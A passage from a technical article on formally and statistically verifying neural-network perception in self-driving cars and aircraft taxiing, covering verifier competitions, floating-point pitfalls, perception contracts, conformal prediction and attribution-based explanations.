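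| Classifiers of indoor objects | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network in the competition. Some of these problems changed only a single pixel. The number of weights therefore matters less than how many ReLUs can be either active or inactive across the input set.

The traffic-sign networks did much worse. The most accurate one classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, yet no tool proved any of the 45 properties. These properties involve only nine test images, and nearly all the networks' weights are restricted to +1 or −1, so a car maker's classifier might do better.

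Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. One competition network, trained to withstand changes of 2/255, classified 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove local robustness for 66%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

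### What the detector proof covers

The detector in the table is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, an older model. It divides the image into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. The condition holds if, for every pixel change within the limit, at least one box still reports the original object with a confidence score above a set threshold. The winning tool proved this for 66 of the 72 problems, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 72.

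This condition closely resembles the requirement that a fire engine's score stay above 0.5. But it doesn't limit false boxes, and it covers only the network's raw output for a single frame, not the tracker or anything after it. The images are also tiny. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view produced a picture 52 pixels wide, each pixel would span two metres at 90 metres away, and a ten-metre fire engine parked sideways would be five pixels long. One competition benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, has 1.2 million input values, nearly as many as an 800 by 600 camera frame. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties.

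The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. The organisers seldom know the right answers in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but a false proof would be hard to catch because the designers of the transformer problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples. ACT was also penalised for seven of its answers on another set of 72 problems.

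One benchmark tests for false proofs by including counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. The winner's only penalty in the main track came from this benchmark, and the fourth-placed tool received eight penalties on it. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

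Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a car's computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds its results. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0 instead of 1, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Szász and colleagues proved that a proof that is correct for the exact network may therefore not hold for the network in use. They also built networks that change their behaviour when they run at a particular precision or add numbers in a particular order. None of the verifiers they tested detected this.

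Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The study used a fast kind of proof. It computes a number $L$ that limits how quickly the gap between the top score and any other can change as the image changes. If the gap for image $x$ is $m(x)$, the network is robust for changes of total size up to $\epsilon$ whenever

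$$m(x) > L\,\epsilon$$

For three ordinary classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false proofs only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. The smallest change an ordinary digital image can record, one brightness level in one pixel, is about 0.004. A search using changes of the sizes researchers normally use found none. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, false proofs appeared for changes of up to 0.009. In-car computers often use shorter formats like this to save time, so developers can't assume the effect is negligible.

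The problem gets much worse when someone deliberately tampers with the network. Murray added a million to every value in one layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. With exact numbers the two steps almost cancel, but rounding numbers that large leaves errors behind. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, and the proof method still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a second image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The study's remedy is to calculate a limit on the rounding error and require the gap to exceed that limit as well. The check still takes only milliseconds per image.

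### From pixel noise to a moving camera

Pixel noise is a poor model of how the view from a car changes. Suppose an 800-pixel-wide frame covers 60 degrees and the camera turns by one degree. The middle of the picture shifts by about 12 pixels, and pixels along the edge of the truck can switch from dark to bright. A noise limit loose enough to allow that change would also allow a plain grey frame with no truck in it. A correct network would not detect a truck in the grey frame, so it could not be proved to detect one in every image within the limit.

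The indoor-object problems in VNN-COMP involve camera movements of only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) consider movements of up to a metre and several degrees. They work at Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, and Safe Intelligence, which verifies neural networks.

Their method relies on the fact that two views of a flat surface are related by a fixed formula, called a homography. If the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, the pixel at horizontal distance $u$ from the centre now shows what used to be at distance

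$$u_0=\frac{f\,(u+f\tan\psi)}{f-u\tan\psi}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. As the angle grows, the pixel sweeps across the original picture and its brightness traces a curve. The method has to enclose this curve between straight-line segments that hold at every angle in the range.

The method first fits the segments to a sample of angles. The curve could still cross a segment between two samples, so the method calculates a bound $L$ on how fast the gap between curve and segment can change with the angle. If the samples are $\delta$ apart, the gap between them can exceed the average of its two sampled values by at most $L\delta/2$. The method divides the range more finely until it has bounded the largest crossing tightly, then moves the segment outwards by that amount. After doing this for every pixel, it passes the segments to a verifier, which checks the network against them.

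For flat rotations of up to five degrees, the newer method took 99 seconds per small photograph to compute the bounds, compared with 910 seconds for the method it builds on. The older method can't handle changes of perspective.

Durand and colleagues then tested networks on 100 images from each of three standard sets. For sideways turns of up to five degrees, they could certify 25% of handwritten digits and 7% of small photographs. They certified no traffic signs under any of the six movements they tried. They conclude that the networks have systematic weaknesses, which is plausible, but a failed proof is weaker evidence than a counterexample. The segments also include some pictures that no camera movement would produce, and 178 of the traffic-sign runs timed out. The results also depend on the size of the movement, since 76% of digits were certified for turns of up to one degree.

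Their last test used a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is in view, to help the pilot decide whether to continue an approach. The classifier had no special training for robustness. They certified 16% of its test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to one degree. A car at 30 m/s travels 10 centimetres in about three thousandths of a second, so even certifying every image for such shifts would not cover the car's movement from one frame to the next.

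The formula suits runways, road markings and signs because they are flat. It also holds for three-dimensional objects if the camera only turns, so a developer could use it for a fire engine at a fixed distance. But as the car approaches, the near end of the fire engine shifts more in the image than the far end, and the formula no longer applies. It also doesn't cover lens flare from beacons.

### An overturned tanker in smoke

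All these proofs start from an image the developer already has. Suppose a tanker has overturned across a freeway and smoke hides half of the tanker. If the developer has no image of such a scene, no neighbourhood of a known image will contain it. The closest known image might show an upright tanker on a clear day, and most of its pixels would differ greatly from those of the new scene. A neighbourhood wide enough to include both would also include pictures of an empty road.

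Murray's check is fast enough that a car could perhaps run something like it while driving. When the tanker came into view, the check would show whether small changes to the frame could alter the detector's output, but not whether that output was right. Local robustness compares the network's output for one image with its outputs for similar images, so a detector that missed the tanker in all of them would pass.

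Local proofs are still useful for scenes the developer has photographed. They can guarantee that slight sensor noise will not make the network miss the fire engine in a particular picture, which no number of test runs could do.

### Input sets from generative models

An input set can be defined with a generative model, a network that turns a few numbers into a picture, instead of as a neighbourhood. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* to verify a controller that steers a small aircraft along a runway using a wing camera. Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two extra numbers that stand for other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. It produces a grey picture of 8 by 16 pixels, the format the controller uses.

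Joining the generator to the controller makes a single network with four inputs instead of 128, few enough for a verifier to cover every combination. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated which steering commands were possible in each. They proved that an aircraft starting on the runway and pointing roughly along it will stay on the runway and settle near the centre line within 16 seconds. The proof holds for every image the generator can produce.

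Verifiers have since become very good at this kind of problem. In VNN-COMP 2026, nine tools settled all 60 problems based on the same network. A harder group of problems used generators that draw a car at a requested distance, in pictures up to 64 pixels square. Each property requires a second network's estimate of the distance to agree with the requested one. The best tools proved 8 of these 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample could mean that the second network misjudged the picture, or that the generator drew the car at the wrong distance.

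The proof therefore depends on what the generator can draw. Katz and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. They also had to narrow the range of the two extra numbers because the generator drew flawed pictures near the limits. A proof about road scenes would cover the overturned tanker only if its generator could draw one, and a generator trained on ordinary traffic might not be able to. Large video generators like Waymo's probably could, but they are presumably far bigger than any network in the competition.

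Other researchers define the set of images differently. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compresses each front-camera image into a few numbers and verifies regions of that smaller space, so the proof depends on how faithfully a decoder turns the numbers back into images. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a three-dimensional model of a scene, made of up to 750,000 coloured blobs that software can fit to photographs. It calculates limits on every pixel for a range of camera positions and angles, accounting for objects that hide one another. With this method, a developer could scan a parked fire engine and calculate limits on what a camera would see while approaching it. The result would apply only to that engine in that light, and only as far as the model matched the real scene.

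None of these approaches settles how to describe all the images a car might encounter, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established mathematical method exists for doing so. But a developer could measure how much a generated set covers. Katz and colleagues did this by finding, for each training image, the closest image their generator could make.

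A similar check could use emergency scenes that weren't used to train the generator. Suppose a developer has proved that a detector finds the obstacle in every picture the generator can produce, and in every image within a small distance of such a picture. The developer then records 3,000 independent scenes and finds that every frame lies within that distance of a generated picture of the same situation. By the zero-failure formula, the developer can be 95% confident that the proof fails to cover at most 1 in 1,000 such scenes. This test would be very hard to pass with full-size frames, because the generator would have to match a real scene almost pixel for pixel.

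Testing the generator takes as many scenes as the road test did, so a proof doesn't remove the need for data on rare events. However, the 3,000 scenes test the generator and not the detector, so after a software update the developer would need a new proof but could reuse the scenes, as long as the camera stayed the same. Any car with that camera could record the scenes, including one with a human driver.

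## Proving the vehicle safe from limits on perception error

Proofs about pixels are difficult because nobody can describe every image a car might meet. A developer can instead set a limit on the error in the perception system's output, such as seven metres in the distance to a truck, and prove that the car stays safe under every error within that limit. This proof leaves out images and deals only with distances, speeds and brakes, which follow simple equations.

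### A contract for the distance to a stopped truck

A limit of this kind is called a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Let $x$ be the true state, here the car's speed and its distance from the truck, and let $M(x)$ be the set of outputs the contract allows in that state. Let $R$ be a set of safe states, such as those in which the car still has room to stop.

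- Conformance: in every state in $R$, and in all the weather and light the contract covers, the perception system's output lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: if the car is in $R$ and its controller acts on any output in $M(x)$, the car is still in $R$ one step later.

If correctness and conformance both hold, a car that starts in $R$ never leaves it. Engineers can prove correctness from the mechanics of the car, but conformance depends on the network, so it needs other evidence.

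Take the car from the earlier examples, which drives at 30 m/s and needs 90 metres to stop on a dry road. The contract is that while the truck is between 150 and 90 metres away, the reported distance is within $e = 7$ metres of the true one. The controller brakes hard at the first frame that puts the truck at 100 metres or less, and keeps braking until the car has stopped. In the worst case the system reports seven metres too many. The truck is then just over 93 metres away when the system reports just over 100, and the controller waits for the next frame. A tenth of a second later the car is three metres closer and brakes with just over 90 metres left, which is enough. In general, the reported distance $B$ at which the car brakes must satisfy

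$$B \ \ge\ 90 + 3 + e$$

If the system reports a distance seven metres too short, the car brakes 107 metres from the truck and stops 17 metres short of it. A looser contract makes this worse. With $e = 20$, the car has to brake at a reported 113 metres and may stop 43 metres short of the truck on a freeway.

Only overestimates of the distance to the truck can cause the car to hit it, so a contract that covers only that collision could ignore underestimates. Failing to detect the truck counts as an infinite overestimate, because the controller then acts as if the road were clear.

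The controller can also use the contract while driving. In a method by Miao and colleagues, it works out which true states could have produced each perception output and acts on the most dangerous of them. If the system reports that the truck is 110 metres away and the error limit is seven metres, the car behaves as if the distance were 103 metres. They tested this on simulated cars that had to keep their lane and follow another vehicle, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used real detectors. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the driving time.

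A second network, trained on about 5,000 examples, supplied the set of possible true states. The set contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases, and Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the set. Their safety theorem assumes the set always contains the true state, so these failures don't contradict it.

### Setting the limit from past errors

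Conformal prediction is a way of getting the seven metres from data. For the truck it works as follows.

1. Record $n$ approaches to stopped trucks, with an independent measurement of the true distance.
2. For each approach, find the largest overestimate in any frame between 150 and 90 metres. This gives one score per approach, however many frames it contains.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
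4. Choose an allowed miss rate $a$ and take the score with rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-a)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 approaches and $a = 0.05$, the rank is 190. If the 190th score is seven metres, the overestimate on the next approach will stay within seven metres with a probability of at least 95%.

This is because, if the next approach comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order, and 190 of those places are within the limit. The scores only have to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. The errors don't have to follow a bell-shaped curve or any other particular distribution.

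The method also reveals the weakness of the hypothetical detector B, which missed the truck completely on one approach in ten. About 20 of its 199 scores would be infinite, so the 190th smallest would probably be infinite and the developer would have no usable limit.

The limit is also infinite when the sample is too small. With 18 approaches and $a = 0.05$, the formula sets the limit at the 19th score, which doesn't exist. A finite limit requires at least $1/a - 1$ scenes, which is 19 for a miss rate of 5%, 999 for 1 in 1,000, and 1,999 for the 1 in 2,000 required in the earlier example.

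This guarantee needs fewer scenes than the 3,000 clean ones in the zero-failure test, but it is weaker. The 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, and a developer who happened to record 999 easy approaches would get a limit that is too small. There is a chance of $0.999^{999}$, or about 37%, that more than 1 in 1,000 future approaches will exceed the largest of the 999 scores. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 approaches, as many as the zero-failure test. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets a separate allowance for unlucky calibration data, which requires assuming that the scores are independent.

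### Ordinary traffic and emergency scenes

The guarantee is an average over scenes like those in the calibration set. Like an overall failure rate, it can hide failures in a rare kind of scene. If 1% of approaches are at emergency scenes, the perception error could exceed a 95% limit at every one of them and still stay within it on 95% of all approaches. If the calibration set contains only ordinary traffic, the guarantee doesn't cover emergency scenes, even if the set has a million approaches.

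A developer can calibrate on emergency scenes alone, but then each kind of scene needs its own examples, at least 19 for a 5% miss rate or 999 for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The invented record of 3,000 scenes includes 90 at night with smoke, which is enough for the 5% rate but far too few for 1 in 1,000.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes a more cautious form of conformal prediction that allows for changes between calibration and use, such as changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms. Methods of this kind usually require an estimate of how large the change could be, which is hard to make for a scene nobody has recorded.

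The car can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction* points out that new safety margins change how the controller behaves, which may change the errors it encounters. For example, a car that brakes earlier also dips its nose earlier, which tilts the camera. A limit measured with the old controller may therefore fail for the new controller built around that limit.

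### Limits that vary with the car's position

A single limit has to cover the worst moment of the approach, so it is looser than necessary everywhere else. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions and calibrates a separate limit for each. For the truck, the limit might be ten metres at distances over 120 metres and four metres at shorter distances. The regions share the allowed miss rate, so if five regions split 5% equally, each gets 1% and needs at least 99 approaches for calibration.

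Reachability analysis then calculates, for each step, a set containing every state the vehicle could be in if all errors stay within the limits. If no set includes a collision, the vehicle is safe with at least the chosen probability.

Geng and colleagues first tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred pictures. They simulated 4,000 runs, using half to set the limits and half to test them. Using seven regions made the reachable sets 21% narrower in total than the best limits that varied with time, and in 95.2% of the test runs the errors never exceeded the limits. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based limits. The benefit was smaller for a one-tenth-scale racing car using lidar to take a corner, where the guaranteed distance from the walls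 rose only from 20 to about 21 centimetres.

The calibration and test runs came from the same simulation with the same kind of noise, so the results show how tight the limits are but not how well they would hold in a new kind of scene. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set can contain the next run with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of things the vehicle could do.

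### An aircraft on a taxiway

Researchers have applied nearly all of these ideas to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for keeping an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), it takes a picture and returns the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading error in degrees. In the simulated version that Katz and colleagues verified, a much smaller network does the same job and the controller sets the steering angle to

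$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated distance and $\hat\theta$ the estimated heading error. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line, as *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports. That study checked the requirement by simulating 30-second runs from different starting positions.

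We can roughly estimate the required contract from the steering formula. Suppose the distance estimate is always off by $b$ metres and the heading estimate by $c$ degrees. The aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero, which is $b + 0.59c$ metres from the line. Errors of one metre and one degree in the same direction would leave it 1.6 metres off, so the contract has to be stricter than that. A full proof must also cover errors that change over time. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates this kind of reasoning. It models the controller and the aircraft without the network, and derives the conditions the network would have to satisfy.

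*Closed-loop Analysis* uses probabilities instead. It divides the aircraft's positions into a few classes and treats TaxiNet as a classifier that sometimes picks the wrong one. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. But such a chain normally treats the error in each frame as independent of earlier errors, so it can underestimate the danger when errors persist over several frames.

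Running the system many times avoids this problem. *SAVER* (2024) started a simulated aircraft five metres from the line and added random noise to every pixel. It needed 381 runs to estimate a probability to within ten percentage points at 99.9% confidence. After 100 metres of taxiing, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within one metre of the line 90% of the time.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, added a shield that blocks unsafe actions. They used a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft and divided its position and heading into 15 states. They kept 15% of their 5,500 camera images for calibration. For each new image, conformal prediction gives a set of states that should include the true one. The shield allows the robot to go left, right or straight on only if that action is acceptable in every state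 in the set.

This generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway than a shield that relied on the network's single best guess. With 95% coverage, the robot seldom ran out of permitted actions. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, the sets were larger and it was very likely to run out. A robotaxi with no permitted action would probably stop, perhaps in front of an ambulance.

The guarantees are weaker than the method's name suggests. The 95% coverage applies to a single image, and if misses were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one in 30 images. Scarbro and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance of failure over a whole run, but only for a system with perfect perception that never gets stuck. With the strictest setting they tested, that limit after 30 steps is $1-0.9^{30}$, or 96%, which is too high to be useful. They also acknowledge that their calibration images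 came from random positions rather than from runs with the shield in place, so they have not established even the single-step guarantee.

### Emergency braking from camera images

Closed-loop verification follows the cycle of image, estimate, action and new position over time. It can use a generated image in place of a measured error limit, as Katz and colleagues did. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the image generator with a smaller one whose inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. On the taxiing task, a version with 50,000 parameters reproduced unseen frames better than an older generator with 2.76 million.

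Their main results are for a car that must stop for a stationary obstacle, which is close to the fire-engine problem. The car starts up to 60 metres away, travelling at up to 30 m/s, and its camera images are 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. With an older generator of greyscale images, they proved the car safe in 6,536 cells and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. With colour images from their own generator, they have so far proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498.

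Akinwande and colleagues found collisions from 35% of the starting states, mostly because of the car's limited braking. Even with perfect perception, a car braking at the model's maximum deceleration of 7.9 m/s² would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states.

The grey version took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The colour version used a simpler perception network than the original benchmark because the original was much harder to verify. However, a network of the original's kind and size measured distance more than twice as accurately as the simpler one. All the images came from a simulator, and nothing proves that the generator's images include those a real camera would record.

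### Taking a proof to a new environment

A developer who has proved a vehicle safe in one city needs to know whether the proof still applies in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use a Markov model but give each perception error a range of probabilities, estimated from data. A program then finds the lowest chance of success those ranges allow. The researchers also collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that its error probabilities fall within the ranges.

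In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a point whose position it could only estimate. Its calculated chance of success was at least 58%, and it succeeded in every run in the original environment. Confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78% in that environment, and zero in ten altered environments where the agent succeeded at most half the time. The researchers left out smaller alterations because they could not be certain whether the model should still apply, so the test doesn't show whether the method would detect a modest change.

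The headline confidence is also a median over all the states, so half of the states could fit the new environment badly without lowering it. At a fire scene, those might be the states nearest the truck. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the lowest value depended too much on states with little data. In one comparison, halving the width of the grid cells raised the proven chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98%, so a low figure may only mean that the grid was too coarse.

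### Checking what a guarantee assumes

Published guarantees often leave out the assumptions about perception they depend on. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but only 8.5% of the labels they gave to assumptions concerned sensing or perception, while over half concerned the mathematical model. They assigned the labels by hand, and some assumptions about perception may be hidden in broader ones about the model.

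A reviewer who receives a proof that a car will stop for a fire engine could check the following.

| Assumption | Check | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The calibration scenes resemble those on the road | Recalculate the limit using emergency scenes only | Errors exceed the limit more often than allowed, often in one kind of scene |
| Each scene is a separate trial | Count fires and trucks instead of frames | Removing one event changes the limit a lot |
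| The recorded true distances are correct | Measure some again with a different instrument | Logged errors are small, but the car stops closer than the log implies |
| The controller is the one used in calibration | Repeat the calibration with the release software | Errors grow after an update |
| The braking model is correct | Test the brakes on wet and dry roads with a full load | The car stops late although perception stayed within its limit |
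| The car starts in a safe state | Ask which starting speeds and distances the proof covers | The car hits a truck just beyond a bend without any breach of the contract |
| Generated images cover what the camera records | Run the network on real frames from known distances | Its estimates fall outside the range proved for generated frames |

Li and colleagues also recommend reporting how a guarantee changes as its assumptions about perception are relaxed. If the system overestimated the distance by eight metres instead of seven, the car that brakes at a reported 100 metres could hit the truck at up to 3.5 m/s (8 mph). With an overestimate of 20 metres, it could hit the truck at up to 12.5 m/s (28 mph). If the system missed the truck altogether, the car would hit it at full speed.

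## Explaining what the network responded to

A limit on perception error comes from approaches that cars have already made, so it may not hold for a kind of scene those approaches didn't include. A developer who knew what the detector responds to in a picture of a fire engine could predict where the limit would fail. For example, if the detector relies on the reflective stripes, a tester can stage an engine with sooty stripes before any car encounters one on the road.

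For safety, an explanation has to predict what the network will do in untested scenes. The remark about stripes implies that covering the stripes will lower the score, and that sticking stripes on a plain van will make the detector more likely to label it a fire engine. No test could contradict a remark that the detector "recognised the vehicle's overall appearance".

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually caused the output, and merely plausible if it sounds right but doesn't. A tester can tell them apart by writing down predictions in advance and checking them. Suppose the tester uses the stripes explanation to predict which picture in each of 20 new pairs will get the higher score. Someone guessing would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 attempts, so 18 correct predictions would be strong evidence for the explanation. The evidence would be much weaker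 if a simpler rule, such as "the nearer truck scores higher", did equally well on the same pairs.

An explanation can meet this standard without anyone looking inside the network. Feldman and colleagues found that scores rose and fell with a beacon at 1.3 Hz, which implies that if the beacon flashed at a different rate, the scores would rise and fall at that rate instead.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the pixels credited with an output, usually as bright patches over the original frame. Gradient methods calculate how much the output score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Occlusion methods cover part of the frame, run the network again and record how far the score drops.

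The two-pixel detector from the section on proofs shows how much these methods can disagree. Its score is

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

For a picture with $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Close to this picture the formula simplifies to $2x_2-0.5$, so the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_2}=2$$

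and a gradient map gives all the credit to the second pixel. For an occlusion map, we black out one pixel at a time. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the score by 0.3, and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 0.8, so the first pixel now gets over a quarter of the credit. If we cover the pixels with mid-grey (0.5) instead of black, the result changes again. Covering the first pixel makes no difference, and covering the second raises the score to 0.5.

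All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Testing whether the stripes matter requires choosing what to replace them with, such as a black patch, red paint or soot. A black patch on the side of a fire engine is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because of the patch rather than the missing stripes.

Occlusion is also slow. Covering each 40-pixel square of an 800 by 600 frame in turn takes 300 runs of the network, while a gradient map takes about as long as a few runs. The extra time matters in a moving car, but hardly at all in a crash investigation.

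For years researchers judged saliency maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests that have become standard. One replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on randomly assigned labels. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal in both cases, but the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues compared these methods to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

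*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review of the field, reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed. It describes a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels, which could classify digits no better than chance. Many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for its answer on a zero. A map that neatly outlines a fire engine may therefore show only where the engine's edges are.

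These first tests used classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to detectors and found that maps for the detector EfficientDet-D0 were of high quality and passed. It also describes a disagreement over the tests. Another group had rebuilt the weight test around pictures with several objects or parts of objects. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, failed the original version but passed the new one.

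In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that attribution maps, and most methods for finding concepts inside a network, can also produce convincing explanations of a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because nobody had corrected for the huge number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its margin of error, and test it against a rival hypothesis.

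Even a map that passes every check shows only where in the image the network responded, not which feature it responded to. A bright patch on the side of a fire engine could mean the stripes, the red paint, the lettering or the contrast with a dark road. Each possibility leads to a different prediction about how the network will respond to the next engine, so the map alone predicts very little. It can still suggest what to test. If the map highlights the beacons' reflection in a wet road, a tester would want to try the same engine on a dry road.

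### Small sets of pixels that provably fix the answer

Some researchers use formal verification to get explanations that are certain to be correct within stated limits. They look for a set $K$ of pixels that is enough to guarantee the output. For an image $x$ and a noise limit $\epsilon$, the network must give the same answer for every image $x'$ that satisfies

$$|x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every pixel } i,\qquad x'_i=x_i\ \text{ for every pixel } i \text{ in } K$$

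In other words, the pixels in $K$ stay as they are, all the others vary within the limit, and the answer doesn't change.

The toy detector illustrates this too. Suppose a picture has $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.6$, both pixels can vary between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score must stay above 0.4. If we hold the second pixel at 0.6, the score is $x_1+0.1$, which is at least 0.5, so fixing that pixel alone keeps the score above 0.4. Fixing only the first pixel at 0.5 doesn't, because the score falls to 0.3 when the second pixel is 0.4.

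*VeriX* (2022) applied this idea to image networks. It goes through the pixels one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether each can vary, along with those already released, without changing the prediction. If so, it releases the pixel. Otherwise, it keeps the pixel in the explanation. The order affects both the size of the explanation and the time it takes to compute. The best order would start with the least important pixels, but the user doesn't yet know which those are. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, a faster version that tests pixels in batches and splits a batch in half when it fails.

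A program can't test each pixel separately and release all those that pass, because two pixels that are harmless alone may change the answer together. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solved this by using bound propagation to calculate the most that each pixel could contribute to each wrong answer. Suppose the right answer leads one wrong answer by 10 units and another by 20. Pixel A could reduce the first lead by at most 2 units and the second by 8, pixel B by 7 and 4, and pixel C by 3 and 3. FAME calculates what percentage of each lead a pixel could remove and takes the larger figure, which is 40% for A, 70% for B and 30% for C. It releases C first because its figure is lowest, and then A, which together could reduce the leads by 5 and 11. Releasing B as well could reduce the first lead by 12, more than the whole lead, so B stays. FAME then recalculates the bounds, which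 are tighter now that fewer pixels are in question, and tries to release more.

The researchers, some of them at Airbus, compared the two programs on small networks that read handwritten digits or recognise ten kinds of traffic sign. The table gives the average number of features (parts of the image) each program had to keep and its average time per image.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
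| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s |

The two fully connected networks each have only two hidden layers of ten neurons. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a somewhat deeper network on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per photograph on a high-end graphics processor. The complete procedure released an average of 241 of the 1,024 pixels over the full set of photographs, so the explanation was about three quarters of the picture, from which a person can learn almost nothing. A small camera frame of 800 by 600 pixels has nearly 470 times as many pixels as these photographs.

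These explanations do make predictions that are certain to be right for the network as the verifier models it, but only for tiny changes. In the traffic-sign tests, released pixels could vary by 1% of the brightness range, so a proof of this kind doesn't cover soot on the stripes. The kept pixels are also easy to misread. Some may not matter at all, because FAME keeps a pixel whenever its bounds are too loose to prove that releasing it is safe. One output can also have several valid explanations with no pixel in common.

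### Finding an "emergency vehicle" feature

Other researchers look for concepts inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, and each number is the output of one neuron. To find an "emergency vehicle" feature, they might collect frames that differ only in the vehicle, such as the same road with a fire engine and with a plain lorry. Let $v$ be the layer's average activations for the frames with an emergency vehicle minus its average activations for the frames without one, scaled to length one. For a new frame with activations $a$, the number $a\cdot v$ measures how strongly the feature is present. If a single neuron represents the feature, $v$ has one large entry and the rest are near zero.

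A high value for fire engines shows that the layer contains information about them, but later layers may never use it. To find out, the researcher switches the feature off by replacing the activations with

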